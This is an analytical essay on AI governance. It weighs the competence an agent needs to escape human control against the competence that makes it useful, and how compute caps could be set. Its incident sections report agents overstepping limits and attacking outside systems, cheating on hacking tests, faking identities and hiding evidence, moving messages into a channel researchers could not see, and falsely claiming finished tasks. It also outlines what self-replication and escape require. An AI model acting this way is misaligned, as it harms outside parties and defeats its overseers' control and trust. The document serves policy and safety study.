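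Stix and colleagues took 12 scenarios from the literature and plotted them by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how difficult it is to interrupt the harm). They distinguish three degrees:

- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- A bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though people can still do it, perhaps at great cost.
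- A strict loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent, such as human extinction.

Each degree may have its own floor. An agent that can cause a worse degree can normally cause a milder one, so the floors should rise in that order. With $D$ for the defences that people put up and the permissions they give,

$$F_{\text{deviation}}(D) \le F_{\text{bounded}}(D) \le F_{\text{strict}}(D)$$

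Stix and colleagues don't set a competence threshold for any of their three degrees of loss of control, and they say the boundaries between them aren't exact. Because researchers understand little about which abilities lead to a loss of control, they recommend limiting what a system can reach and what it may do. This approach suits cases where competence isn't the problem. A mediocre agent in charge of a power station could do more damage than a brilliant one without internet access. If a company had handed so much work to a mediocre agent that switching it off would ruin the business, people could lose control even if the agent didn't resist. A limit on competence can't rule that out, so a minimum competence for loss of control is only meaningful for agents that would stay out of control through their own abilities.

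### The replication threshold of 2023

Whoever runs a computer can normally switch off an agent on it. An agent that could copy itself to other computers, and pay for them, would be much harder to stop. In 2023 a researcher at ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, tried to work out how competent such an agent would have to be. The researcher's proposal, a rough draft for comment and not the group's official position, called this threshold "autonomous replication and adaptation".

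Suppose somebody leaves an agent in an unmonitored data centre with internet access, a little money, its own scaffold and a copy of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). To reach the threshold, the agent must earn more than it costs to run, spend the profit on more computing power and install working copies of itself on it. It must also adapt when conditions change and be able to withstand attempts to stop it.

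Nobody can safely test whether an agent could earn billions or hide from the police for years, so the proposal makes four simplifying assumptions. The agent only has to get from one copy to a few, and evaluators assume it could carry on from there. Its resilience to opposition only has to be plausible. The agent has to cope with moderate changes, such as a website closing or a bank tightening its checks, but not with upheavals. Where a real trial would be unsafe or impractical, evaluators assume favourable circumstances. All four assumptions make the threshold easier to reach, so an agent could reach it and still fail in the real world. Erring in this direction is sensible for a warning sign, but the threshold is probably below the minimum competence needed for a lasting escape.

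Judging an agent against this threshold would still be expensive and subjective, so the proposal also sketches two lists of concrete tasks. Almost any agent past the threshold could do the "necessary" tasks, such as opening email and cloud accounts, installing a small language model or fixing a minor bug in its own browsing tool. An agent that can do all of them may still be far below the threshold. The "borderline" tasks are harder, and an agent that can't do one of them might still be able to replicate. They include building a booking website for a client who pays about $2,000, managing a human designer, and running a model that is too large for one chip. Under the proposed rule, a developer would write a fuller list of borderline tasks and ensure that nobody could use any of its models to build an agent that completes a certain share of them, such as half.

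This rule amounts to a competence floor that specifies the test and the pass mark. It covers any agent that somebody could build on the model, just as the floor depends on the best available scaffold. The pass mark is its weak point because the tasks aren't equally necessary. Several of the borderline tasks are alternative ways of earning money, and an agent needs only one that works. An agent that completes 40% of the list might therefore have everything it needs, while another could complete 90% and still fail to sustain itself because it can't keep a server running.

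### Four component abilities

*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a test from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the parts of replication separately. It divides replication into four abilities and tests them with 86 tasks in 20 groups.

| Ability | What the models of early 2025 could do | Where they struggled |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the model's weights | Copy them out past simple security | More realistic defences |
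| Obtaining money and computing power | Rent cloud computers, handle cryptocurrency, sometimes persuade simulated people to give money | Identity checks, which every model failed |
| Replicating onto new computers | Write programs that spread copies of themselves | Deploying working copies across a network |
| Persisting there | Some of the component tasks | Setting up robust, lasting deployments |

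The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 15 of the 20 groups, and 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. To pass, a model needed a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If attempts are independent, a success rate of 6.7% per attempt is enough, because $1 - 0.933^{10} \approx 0.5$. An agent with a 6.7% chance at each of the four abilities would get through all four about once in 50,000 tries if it had one attempt at each, and about once in 16 if it had ten. Outside a laboratory, each failed attempt also gives somebody a chance to notice the agent.

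An accompanying post, AISI's *RepliBench*, concludes that a model that can't do the component tasks probably can't replicate, but a model that can do them all won't necessarily manage the whole process. The first claim is less certain than it seems because a model that avoids a task gets the same score as one that can't do it. Some models claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, and others noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to go on. The test may therefore overstate the least competence a model needs to replicate.

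An agent might need to hack both to steal its own weights and to keep control of a computer. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated the doubling time of the 80% horizon on hacking tasks at 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of 8 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend and succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's small suite. In a simulated company network where the full attack takes 32 steps, Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

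Luck can strongly affect a result from only ten attempts. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%. AISI also warns that these results don't show how agents would do against defended company systems, which an escaping agent would have to deal with.

### Starting and lasting

An agent needs to succeed only once to start a loss of control. If 200 attempts each have a 1% chance, and they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

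$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%$$

To last, an agent has to survive every day. If it has a 95% chance of surviving each day, its chance of surviving 90 days is $0.95^{90}$, or about 1%.

| Chance of surviving each day | 30 days | 90 days | A year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 21% | 1% | About 0% |
| 99% | 74% | 40% | 3% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 91% | 69% |

An agent therefore needs only a low success rate to start but a very high one to survive. On METR's fitted curve for GPT-5, the 50% time horizon has to double about 16 times before success on tasks of a given length rises from 1% to 99%. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is about five years of progress. The estimate extends the curve far beyond its data and treats starting and surviving as tasks of equal length, so it shows only that the competence needed to start and the competence needed to survive could be years apart.

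Neither calculation is reliable if the trials aren't independent. In METR's tests, repeated runs of the same task mostly end the same way, so 200 attempts on one well-secured server might all fail for the same reason. An agent that tried 200 different servers would come closer to the 87%. The risk of discovery also changes from day to day. An agent that has found a forgotten server may be safer on its sixtieth day than on its first, but in much greater danger once somebody starts looking for it.

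An agent that can copy itself can also last without being good at hiding. A copy with a 95% chance of surviving each day lasts about 20 days on average. If it makes more than one new copy in that time, on average, the number of copies tends to grow. But this again assumes that people find the copies one at a time. If the traces of one copy lead to all the others, people can shut them all down on the same day.

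### What agents inside AI companies could do in early 2026

METR's findings at four AI companies match the distinction between starting and lasting. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have begun a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored them.

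In its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, METR judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. That is, the agents couldn't have hidden a large deployment from an active company investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

An agent inside a company can skip some of the tasks in RepliBench. It already runs on the company's computers, so it doesn't need to earn money or pass an identity check, and it may not need to steal any weights. But the company's staff can investigate it and cut it off. An agent probably needs less competence to escape human control from inside a company than from outside, but it is less clear how the two compare in the competence needed to stay out of control.

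The agents couldn't last partly because they were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do than at software. They completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, as in finding security holes or rebuilding an existing program. An agent needs little of those three skills to write good code, but it needs all of them to survive an investigation.

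METR found that agents faced with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The claim that agents "plausibly had the motive" therefore rests on their cutting corners to complete tasks, which is a poor guide to how many would start a rogue deployment.

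METR's conclusions are judgements and don't put a probability on any outcome. Companies could withdraw without anyone outside knowing, and could redact what they liked. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its assessment, partly to preserve its working relationships. The exercise covers only agents from February and March 2026, before Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra came out, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The findings therefore suggest that an agent needs more competence to last outside human control than the best models of March 2026 had, but not how much more.

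### Agents that got out of their tests

Several incidents in 2026 show what agents did when they had a chance to reach real systems. These incidents are evidence about the agents' competence, but also about their motives and how well people had contained them.

AISI tested five leading models on hacking exercises, with 475 runs per model, and found that all five sometimes broke the rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs and Claude Mythos Preview, one of the strongest of the five, in 7.8%. AISI found no clear link between competence and cheating, and attributes much of the cheating to how developers train their models. Five recent models from two companies are too few to show whether such a link exists, and the tests didn't include much weaker models. Still, the results suggest that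 greater competence doesn't by itself make an agent more likely to break rules, although it may make the agent more likely to succeed when it does.

In one of these tests, AISI had set up a task wrongly, which made it impossible to solve. A model kept trying, and it ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that the attempt could have succeeded if its systems had been less secure. A model that failed at AISI could therefore have got through at a laboratory with weaker security, which is why the competence floor depends on the defences $D$.

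AISI's *Incident Report* describes a more serious case. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI had run one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the internet against real people and organisations. The agents didn't need to break out, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some safety filters to see what they could do.

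Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* appears to describe the same incident. It reports that Anthropic's Mythos model created fake identities to persuade people to approve its actions and tried to conceal the evidence, without instructions to do either. Concealment is one of the abilities METR had found weak in March. But this attempt didn't last long, since AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

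OpenAI's case provides more evidence about competence. Eastern Eye reported that during hacking tests, a group of OpenAI's agents left messages for one another in an internal database and found another channel when researchers closed that one. OpenAI agents also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Decoder wrote at the time that they wanted the solution to a benchmark, but METR later investigated and concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Either motive is narrow, but the agents coordinated, got round an obstacle and attacked a company's systems.

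Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents. In Anthropic's case, faulty test set-ups gave the agents a way out, but the agents still needed skill to break into the systems of three outside organisations.

These incidents are mostly evidence about how competent an agent must be to deviate, and much weaker evidence about how competent it must be to last outside human control. They show that mid-2026 models were competent enough to deviate when containment was weak, and older models may have been too. But the agents seem to have been pursuing the tasks their testers had set, and if they weren't trying to survive, the incidents don't show whether they could have.

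### Agents that speed up AI research

Agents could also hasten a loss of control while still under supervision, by helping people build more competent models. The end point would be recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor with no human involvement.

METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 looking for signs that AI progress was accelerating at Anthropic. According to the results quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain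 the change.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, and thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. If AI accounted for 80% of the extra 0.9, it alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

The estimate depends a good deal on how one analyses the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across methods, and 1.4 when models from other companies are included. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The figure could also turn out too low if agents take over more of the research.

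Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates of their own productivity gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those using the newest internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, since a person's own speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company.

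Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details could help other developers go faster.

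Acceleration brings models to the loss-of-control floor sooner without lowering it. Suppose the best models are two years short of the floor at the old pace. At 1.9 times that pace, they would reach it in about 13 months. At 1.1 and 2.9 times, the ends of Lorica's range, they would need about 22 months and 8 months, respectively.

METR's interviewees said the agents behind the speed-up worked mainly as assistants, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. According to McCandlish's summary, METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. An agent therefore seems to need only the competence of a useful assistant to contribute to this route, so one that has passed the economic floor for AI research can already do so.

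That makes it hard to set a warning threshold at the right level. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research. By November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). KSL reported that METR also said Anthropic's public report in August understated the acceleration (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

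### Which floor comes first

The simplest argument that an agent needs more competence to escape human control than to be economically useful is that an employer helps the agent, while a defender works against it. By the break-even rules, an agent whose user catches every failure can be worth using at a 12% success rate, whereas an escaped agent may need a daily survival rate above 99%. The 2023 replication threshold also includes an economic test, because the agent must earn enough to cover its own costs.

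The record so far suggests that, for work that is easy to check, agents become useful before they can escape human control. Programmers were using agents in 2025, when AISI found that the best models struggled to set up a lasting deployment. In March 2026, agents could complete weeks of software work but still couldn't have withstood a determined attempt to shut them down. The gap was probably at least a year, though the evidence shows it only for bounded losses of control and worse.

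A single harmful act can take less competence than useful work. An agent that pays suppliers with nobody checking needs a success rate of about 98% to be worth using if a failure costs $5,000, but an agent that does harm needs to succeed only once, and whoever runs it may make hundreds of attempts. The AISI incident fits this view, because 10 runs in 122 were enough to affect real people. Agents that failed most of their challenges could still have caused it. But a single harmful act is often a deviation, which people can contain, and nobody has shown that an agent with a low success rate could cause great damage this way.

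Arguably, the two floors are the same, because earning a living and staying free both require an agent to carry out long tasks without losing track. AISI's 4.7-month doubling time for hacking is close to the 4.2 months that Help Net Security cites from METR for software. The borderline tasks of the 2023 proposal also include ordinary paid work, such as building the client's website. If both depend on the same ability, any model good enough to employ on long projects would be nearly good enough to escape.

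However, similar growth rates are weak evidence for this. Horizons on visual computer use grew about as fast as those on software but stayed far shorter. A common ability can raise two skills together and still leave one years behind the other. Stealth may lag for some time because developers get the fastest gains on tasks whose results a program can check, and it is hard to write a program that checks whether an agent would fool a human investigator. Hacking is easier to score, which may be why it has kept pace with software.

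The evidence therefore supports only a partial ranking by the competence required. Deviations need less competence than unchecked work, and a lasting escape needs more than easily checked work. It is unclear whether a lasting escape needs more or less competence than unchecked work, because both demand reliability close to 99% and METR's data can't measure time horizons at that level. There is no empirical evidence on how much competence a strict loss of control needs.

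Which floor is lower may also change, because the two depend on different things. Better scaffolds can lower both, and quicker ways of checking an agent's work can lower the economic floor. People can raise the loss-of-control floor without changing any model, by securing servers, tightening identity checks and practising how to shut down a rogue deployment. The same model could therefore be safely below the loss-of-control floor in one company and above it in another.

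## Which floor a compute cap should aim at

Some companies defend themselves against their own agents much better than others, but a legislator has to write one cap for all of them. Where to put it depends on whether agents become worth using before they can escape human control. If they do, a cap between the two floors allows useful agents and rules out dangerous ones. If the order is reversed, any cap that prevents an escape also prevents useful agents.

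According to the evidence, the economic floor is lower only for easily checked work, so a compute cap could allow an agent that writes code against a test suite but may rule out one that pays suppliers without supervision.

Let $m(C, t)$ be the highest competence that any developer can reach in year $t$ with a training run of $C$ FLOP. A cap of $C$ lies between the floors if

$$F_{\text{economic}} \le m(C, t) < F_{\text{loss of control}}$$

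A compute cap restricts new training but leaves existing models in use, so the left-hand condition matters less than it seems to. If today's agents are useful and can't escape, a government could forbid all further training and people would still have those agents. But if an existing model is above the loss-of-control floor, no limit on new training will make it safe.

### MIRI's low line

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) drafts a treaty to be led by the United States and China. It was written for the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI built with current methods to be catastrophic. The treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors,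 who check that the developer uses only techniques on an approved list. The treaty also bans post-training (further training of a finished model) above 10^23 FLOP for existing models.

The treaty targets superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. In a post on the treaty's thresholds, MIRI says it wants the world to have the most advanced AI that doesn't substantially increase catastrophic risk. MIRI would rather limit abilities directly, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until someone has trained it, by which point it might be too late.

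MIRI says nobody knows how much compute is needed for a superintelligence or for an automated AI researcher, both of which it fears, so it doesn't claim to know that 10^24 FLOP is the right number. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. It therefore set the cap far below the compute used to train the leading models of 2025, at a level where a training run costs about a million dollars.

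Practical considerations kept the lines from being set lower. Sixteen H100s, a common type of AI chip, take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, so hobbyists are unlikely to cross that line by accident. The same 16 chips, the largest cluster the treaty leaves unmonitored, would need 730 days to reach 10^24. The treaty also lets its technical body approve larger runs for uses it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

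### Aguirre's caps on training and speed

Aguirre targets systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and he would regulate those that lack one of the three, such as self-driving cars, more lightly. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, adds speed thresholds to his reporting threshold of 10^25 FLOP and his cap of 10^27 FLOP. Developers would also report models that run faster than 10^18 FLOP per second, and governments would forbid any that run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second.

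The speed cap equals the combined full speed of about 100,000 H100s. The 10^27 cap covers all the compute used to produce an output, including running the model. A system at the maximum speed would need 116 days to use that much compute just by running the model.

These caps are meant to stop a runaway to superintelligence. Aguirre concedes that a compute limit is "a somewhat blunt tool" and is unlikely to stop dangerous AGI unless the limit is quite low. For systems below the caps, he relies on strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if they weren't careless, and on licences that require proof of safety.

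One of the exemptions from strict liability could cover agents. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* exempt AI if it is weak, narrow or passive, or if its compute is below a threshold at least ten times lower than the caps. That threshold could be as high as 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b, released in 2025, with about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so a model like it could then be exempt on compute alone, however autonomous its scaffold made it.

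### Stopping general agents altogether

A cap could also aim to stop people from building general agents at all, either because any of them might lead to something uncontrollable or because they take people's jobs. MIRI describes, but doesn't adopt, a version of this goal in which the thresholds are so low that nobody ever trains a model more capable than those that already exist. It suggests that this might suit people worried about job loss, since even marginal improvements to current AI could greatly affect employment.

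The safety argument can start from Barnett's broad definition of a dangerous model, which also covers models that could substantially help to build a harmful model. Barnett doesn't propose a ban on agents, but anyone who thinks every general agent fits his definition has a reason to want a ban.

A compute cap comes too late to prevent general agents. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes both models as designed for agentic workflows, with web search and code execution, and anyone can download them. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, gpt-oss-120b runs on a single chip with 80 GB of memory, and gpt-oss-20b runs on consumer devices with 16 GB. A cap could keep future general agents from being better than these two, but both would remain available.

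### Limiting use instead of training

Others doubt that a training cap can target agency. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and describes fixed thresholds as shortsighted. On this view, governments should control how people use models.

A government could limit what agents are allowed to access and do, as Stix and colleagues recommend. But this only works if whoever runs the agent obeys the rule, and a person with a downloaded model can ignore it.

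A government could also limit running compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that policymakers who ignore it risk underestimating a model's impact, because developers can reach the same performance with less training compute and more running compute. But a limit such as Aguirre's 10^20 FLOP per second is about 100,000 times the speed of one H100, so it would affect very large or very fast systems, not ordinary agents. A limit low enough to affect ordinary agents would have to cover single chips.

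The narrowest option is to restrict compute for AI research done by AI. Barnett suggests that monitors could look for prohibited workloads of this kind or check that chips run only approved models. He expects this to be much harder than monitoring training.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern running models, treats compute thresholds as a useful first screen for models that may be highly capable, with other rules taking over once a model exists.

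### Legal thresholds that forbid nothing

Existing laws use training compute to decide which models face extra duties. The EU's AI Act places them on general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP because they may pose systemic risks. California's SB 53 applies to "frontier" models above 10^26 FLOP, counting fine-tuning. Neither law forbids training above its threshold. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* reported that every compute threshold it reviewed triggers duties based on training, and that none attaches a duty to running a model.

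A reader of MIRI's post saw signs of retreat in the EU's plans to simplify its AI rules and in a US executive order that undermined SB 53. The EU's simplification law took effect in July 2026 and postponed duties for high-risk uses of AI, which are separate from the duties that depend on compute. The Commission can raise or lower the EU's compute threshold fairly quickly because it doesn't need a full vote in Parliament, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025).

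The thresholds in proposed bans vary far more than those in law. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them give a number, namely Aguirre's, the treaty by Scher and colleagues, Al Ramiah's, and Miotti's.

| Rule | Duties, monitoring or licensing from | Training ban above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah | Not specified | 10^25 FLOP |
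| Miotti | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | No ban |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | No ban |

The strictest ban sets its compute threshold a thousand times lower than the loosest, and ten times lower than the level at which the EU starts to impose extra requirements. A threshold that works well for a reporting duty may be a poor choice for a ban, because including too many models in a reporting duty only creates some paperwork for their developers, while banning them deprives the world of those models.

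### How far a fixed number drifts

A cap can only be aimed at a floor if the same number of FLOP keeps producing about the same competence, and it doesn't. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of $g$ each year, a cap of $C$ allows after $t$ years what would take

$$C \cdot g^{\,t}$$

If methods become three times as efficient each year, 10^24 FLOP in two years will do what 9 × 10^24 FLOP does with today's methods. If they become six times as efficient each year, it will do what 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP does now, which is above the EU's threshold. Barnett cites estimates of the yearly gain that range from threefold to 60-fold.

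Training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that anyone can download, and about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120b, so both are just above MIRI's line. The table shows how soon a model trained below that line could match gpt-oss-120b, and how soon it could match a model that needs 10^27 FLOP today.

| Yearly gain | What 10^24 FLOP equals after two years | Matches gpt-oss-120b after | Matches a 10^27 model after |
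|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10^24 | 18 months | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10^25 | 11 months | 3.9 years |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10^27 | 5 months | 1.7 years |

The months in the third column start from the methods of August 2025, when OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b. If methods improve sixfold a year, a developer could have matched that model by November 2026 with about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half of what MIRI's treaty allows. If they improve threefold a year, matching it would have taken about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 30% more than the treaty allows.

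These averages also smooth over sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another invention of that size would let models trained under a 10^24 cap surpass gpt-oss-120b at once, with little warning.

### Where the floors are in FLOP

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) gives METR's 50% time horizons as 42 minutes for gpt-oss-120b and 27 minutes for DeepSeek-R1. Both figures probably come from METR's first task suite, since METR remeasured only 14 of its 33 models on the second. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) puts R1's autonomy at roughly the level of the leading models of September 2024.

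The 42-minute horizon of gpt-oss-120b is enough for some useful work. If its success rate falls with task length as steeply as GPT-5's, and the costs are those in the earlier example, it is worth using on tasks of up to about eight hours when the user catches every failure, but only up to about 20 seconds when nobody checks. On these assumptions, developers needed no more than 5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2025 to pass the economic floor for easily checked work. They may have needed much more for harder work, since even GPT-5 had an expenditure horizon of zero on the NanoGPT speedrun.

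No comparable estimate exists for the loss-of-control floor. METR's findings on rogue deployments are about companies' internal models, and developers don't generally publish how much compute those models used. The best evidence about competence therefore comes from models whose FLOP is unknown, and the models with the best FLOP evidence are weaker.

Even among models with known compute, FLOP is a poor guide to competence as an agent. R1 and gpt-oss-120b differ by a quarter in compute but by more than half in time horizon. According to *LLMs4All*, gpt-oss-120b nearly equals OpenAI's o4-mini on core reasoning benchmarks. But o4-mini's listed time horizon is 77 minutes, almost twice that of gpt-oss-120b. A regulator who used compute to predict reasoning scores, and those scores to predict competence as an agent, could be wrong at both steps.

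*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls compute a pragmatic proxy that regulators can count objectively and apply before a dangerous model exists. The case for using it doesn't depend on it measuring competence accurately. METR's time horizons are far more informative about competence, but METR can measure them only after somebody has trained the model.

### What counts towards the cap

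The totals for R1 and gpt-oss-120b also depend on how regulators count. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training. For a model pre-trained with 10^24 FLOP, that is less than 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts under MIRI's treaty, so a developer could usually fine-tune such a model without reporting it.

The treaty's separate limit on post-training is most restrictive for models trained before the treaty takes effect. If such a model took 10^26 FLOP to train, the 10^23 FLOP limit would allow further training equal to 0.1% of that. This would prevent some useful changes, but *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* says that the extra training that teaches a model to reason for longer can be extremely efficient. So it is unclear whether 0.1% is small enough to keep a strong model from becoming a much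 better agent.

*Beyond Training* lists four ways to get the abilities of a leading model while staying under a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model, or run one for much longer than is normally efficient. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's output, is a similar loophole if regulators count only the small model's training.

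Aguirre's accounting rules close part of this gap. A small model's total includes the training of the large model whose output it learned from, and a fine-tuned model's total includes its original training. For example, a model that took 10^23 FLOP to train on the output of a 10^27 model would count as slightly above 10^27, and Aguirre's cap would forbid it. The rule is hard to apply to a model like gpt-oss-120b. *LLMs4All* reports that OpenAI drew on methods from its most advanced internal systems to train the model, but a regulator would have to know whether those systems also supplied training data.

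Neither proposal counts the scaffold. In MIRI's treaty, the definition of the methods used to create leading models excludes anything that doesn't change a model's parameters, such as prompting. That probably leaves most scaffolds lawful, so the cap has to be low enough to work even if scaffolds improve.

### Why MIRI would also restrict research

Scher and colleagues at MIRI would slow the drift in thresholds by restricting research that makes general AI systems significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research on more efficient chips and on training outside monitored facilities. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but necessary here, because AI could still improve through better methods if only compute were limited.

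If the yearly gain is threefold, 10^24 FLOP will do in ten years what 5.9 × 10^28 does today. If restrictions cut the yearly gain to 1.2 times, it will do what 6 × 10^24 does today, which is only slightly more than gpt-oss-120b used. Even imperfect restrictions would greatly extend the useful life of a cap, as long as they stopped most progress.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 kinds of mechanism that governments could use to check others' compliance, but leaves open which research they should ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to the restricted research, few enough that inspectors could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that monitored training runs used only approved techniques, since an unfamiliar technique would suggest secret research.

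Barnett points out that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft treaty in 2025, it wasn't obvious to them that existing models could. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest this was changing by October 2026. If the trend continues, research restrictions will have to cover what existing models do, and a treaty that allows people to keep running those models will be much harder to enforce.

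### Which tests the positions rely on

None of the proposals states a pass mark on any of the four tests, but each rests on an idea of what makes an agent dangerous or useful. MIRI relies most on success at real, open-ended work, specifically AI research, because it fears an automated researcher that could design its own successors. Scher and colleagues also cite the growing length of tasks that AI can complete as evidence that AI is getting better at pursuing goals. Their definition of superintelligence implies that it could recover from new obstacles too, since people would resist a plan to destroy humanity.

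Aguirre relies mainly on operation without supervision. His appendixes call a system strongly autonomous if it can do many-step tasks without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. The second condition effectively means judging a system with the best available scaffold. He lists GPT-4 as lacking strong autonomy. This is debatable because programmers built agents on GPT-4 in 2023. Whether those agents worked well enough depends on the pass mark, which he doesn't give.

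If a ban on general agents is meant to protect jobs, the relevant test is real work, because an agent that passes only benchmarks replaces nobody. The cost of checking an agent's work also matters, because it affects how reliable the agent must be to take over a job. People who want the ban for safety would treat almost any pass on any test as enough, so they would aim at the lowest floor.

People who would limit how AI is used don't need a floor for training, but they still need tests. A rule that requires approval before an agent acts depends on what people contribute when they approve, which the test of unsupervised operation measures. A rule about AI research needs a test on real research to show which models it should cover. Regulators could run these tests on finished models, whereas a compute cap has to work before the model exists.

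### What a wrong guess costs

If a cap is too high, somebody may train an agent that can stay out of human control, and lowering the cap afterwards doesn't remove that agent. Barnett notes that ordinary training leaves many copies of a model on different chips, that the largest open models take up about a terabyte, and that nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. Governments would then have to control who runs the model.

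If a cap is too low, the world loses models that would have been safe and useful. Existing agents would remain, which limits the loss, but it grows every year that a better medical or coding assistant doesn't arrive. Low caps are also harder to enforce. MIRI says that 100,000 chips on a 10^26 run are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips on a 10^24 run. At full speed, 1,000 H100s would finish the smaller run in 12 days. If efficiency kept tripling every year and a government lowered a 10^24 cap to match, the cap would be about 4 × 10^21 after five years, which 16 H100s can reach in three days.

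One can compare the two errors with a simple rule. Suppose that a lower cap gives up benefits worth $B$ and reduces the chance of a catastrophe that costs $D$ by $\Delta p$. The lower cap is better if

$$\Delta p > \frac{B}{D}$$

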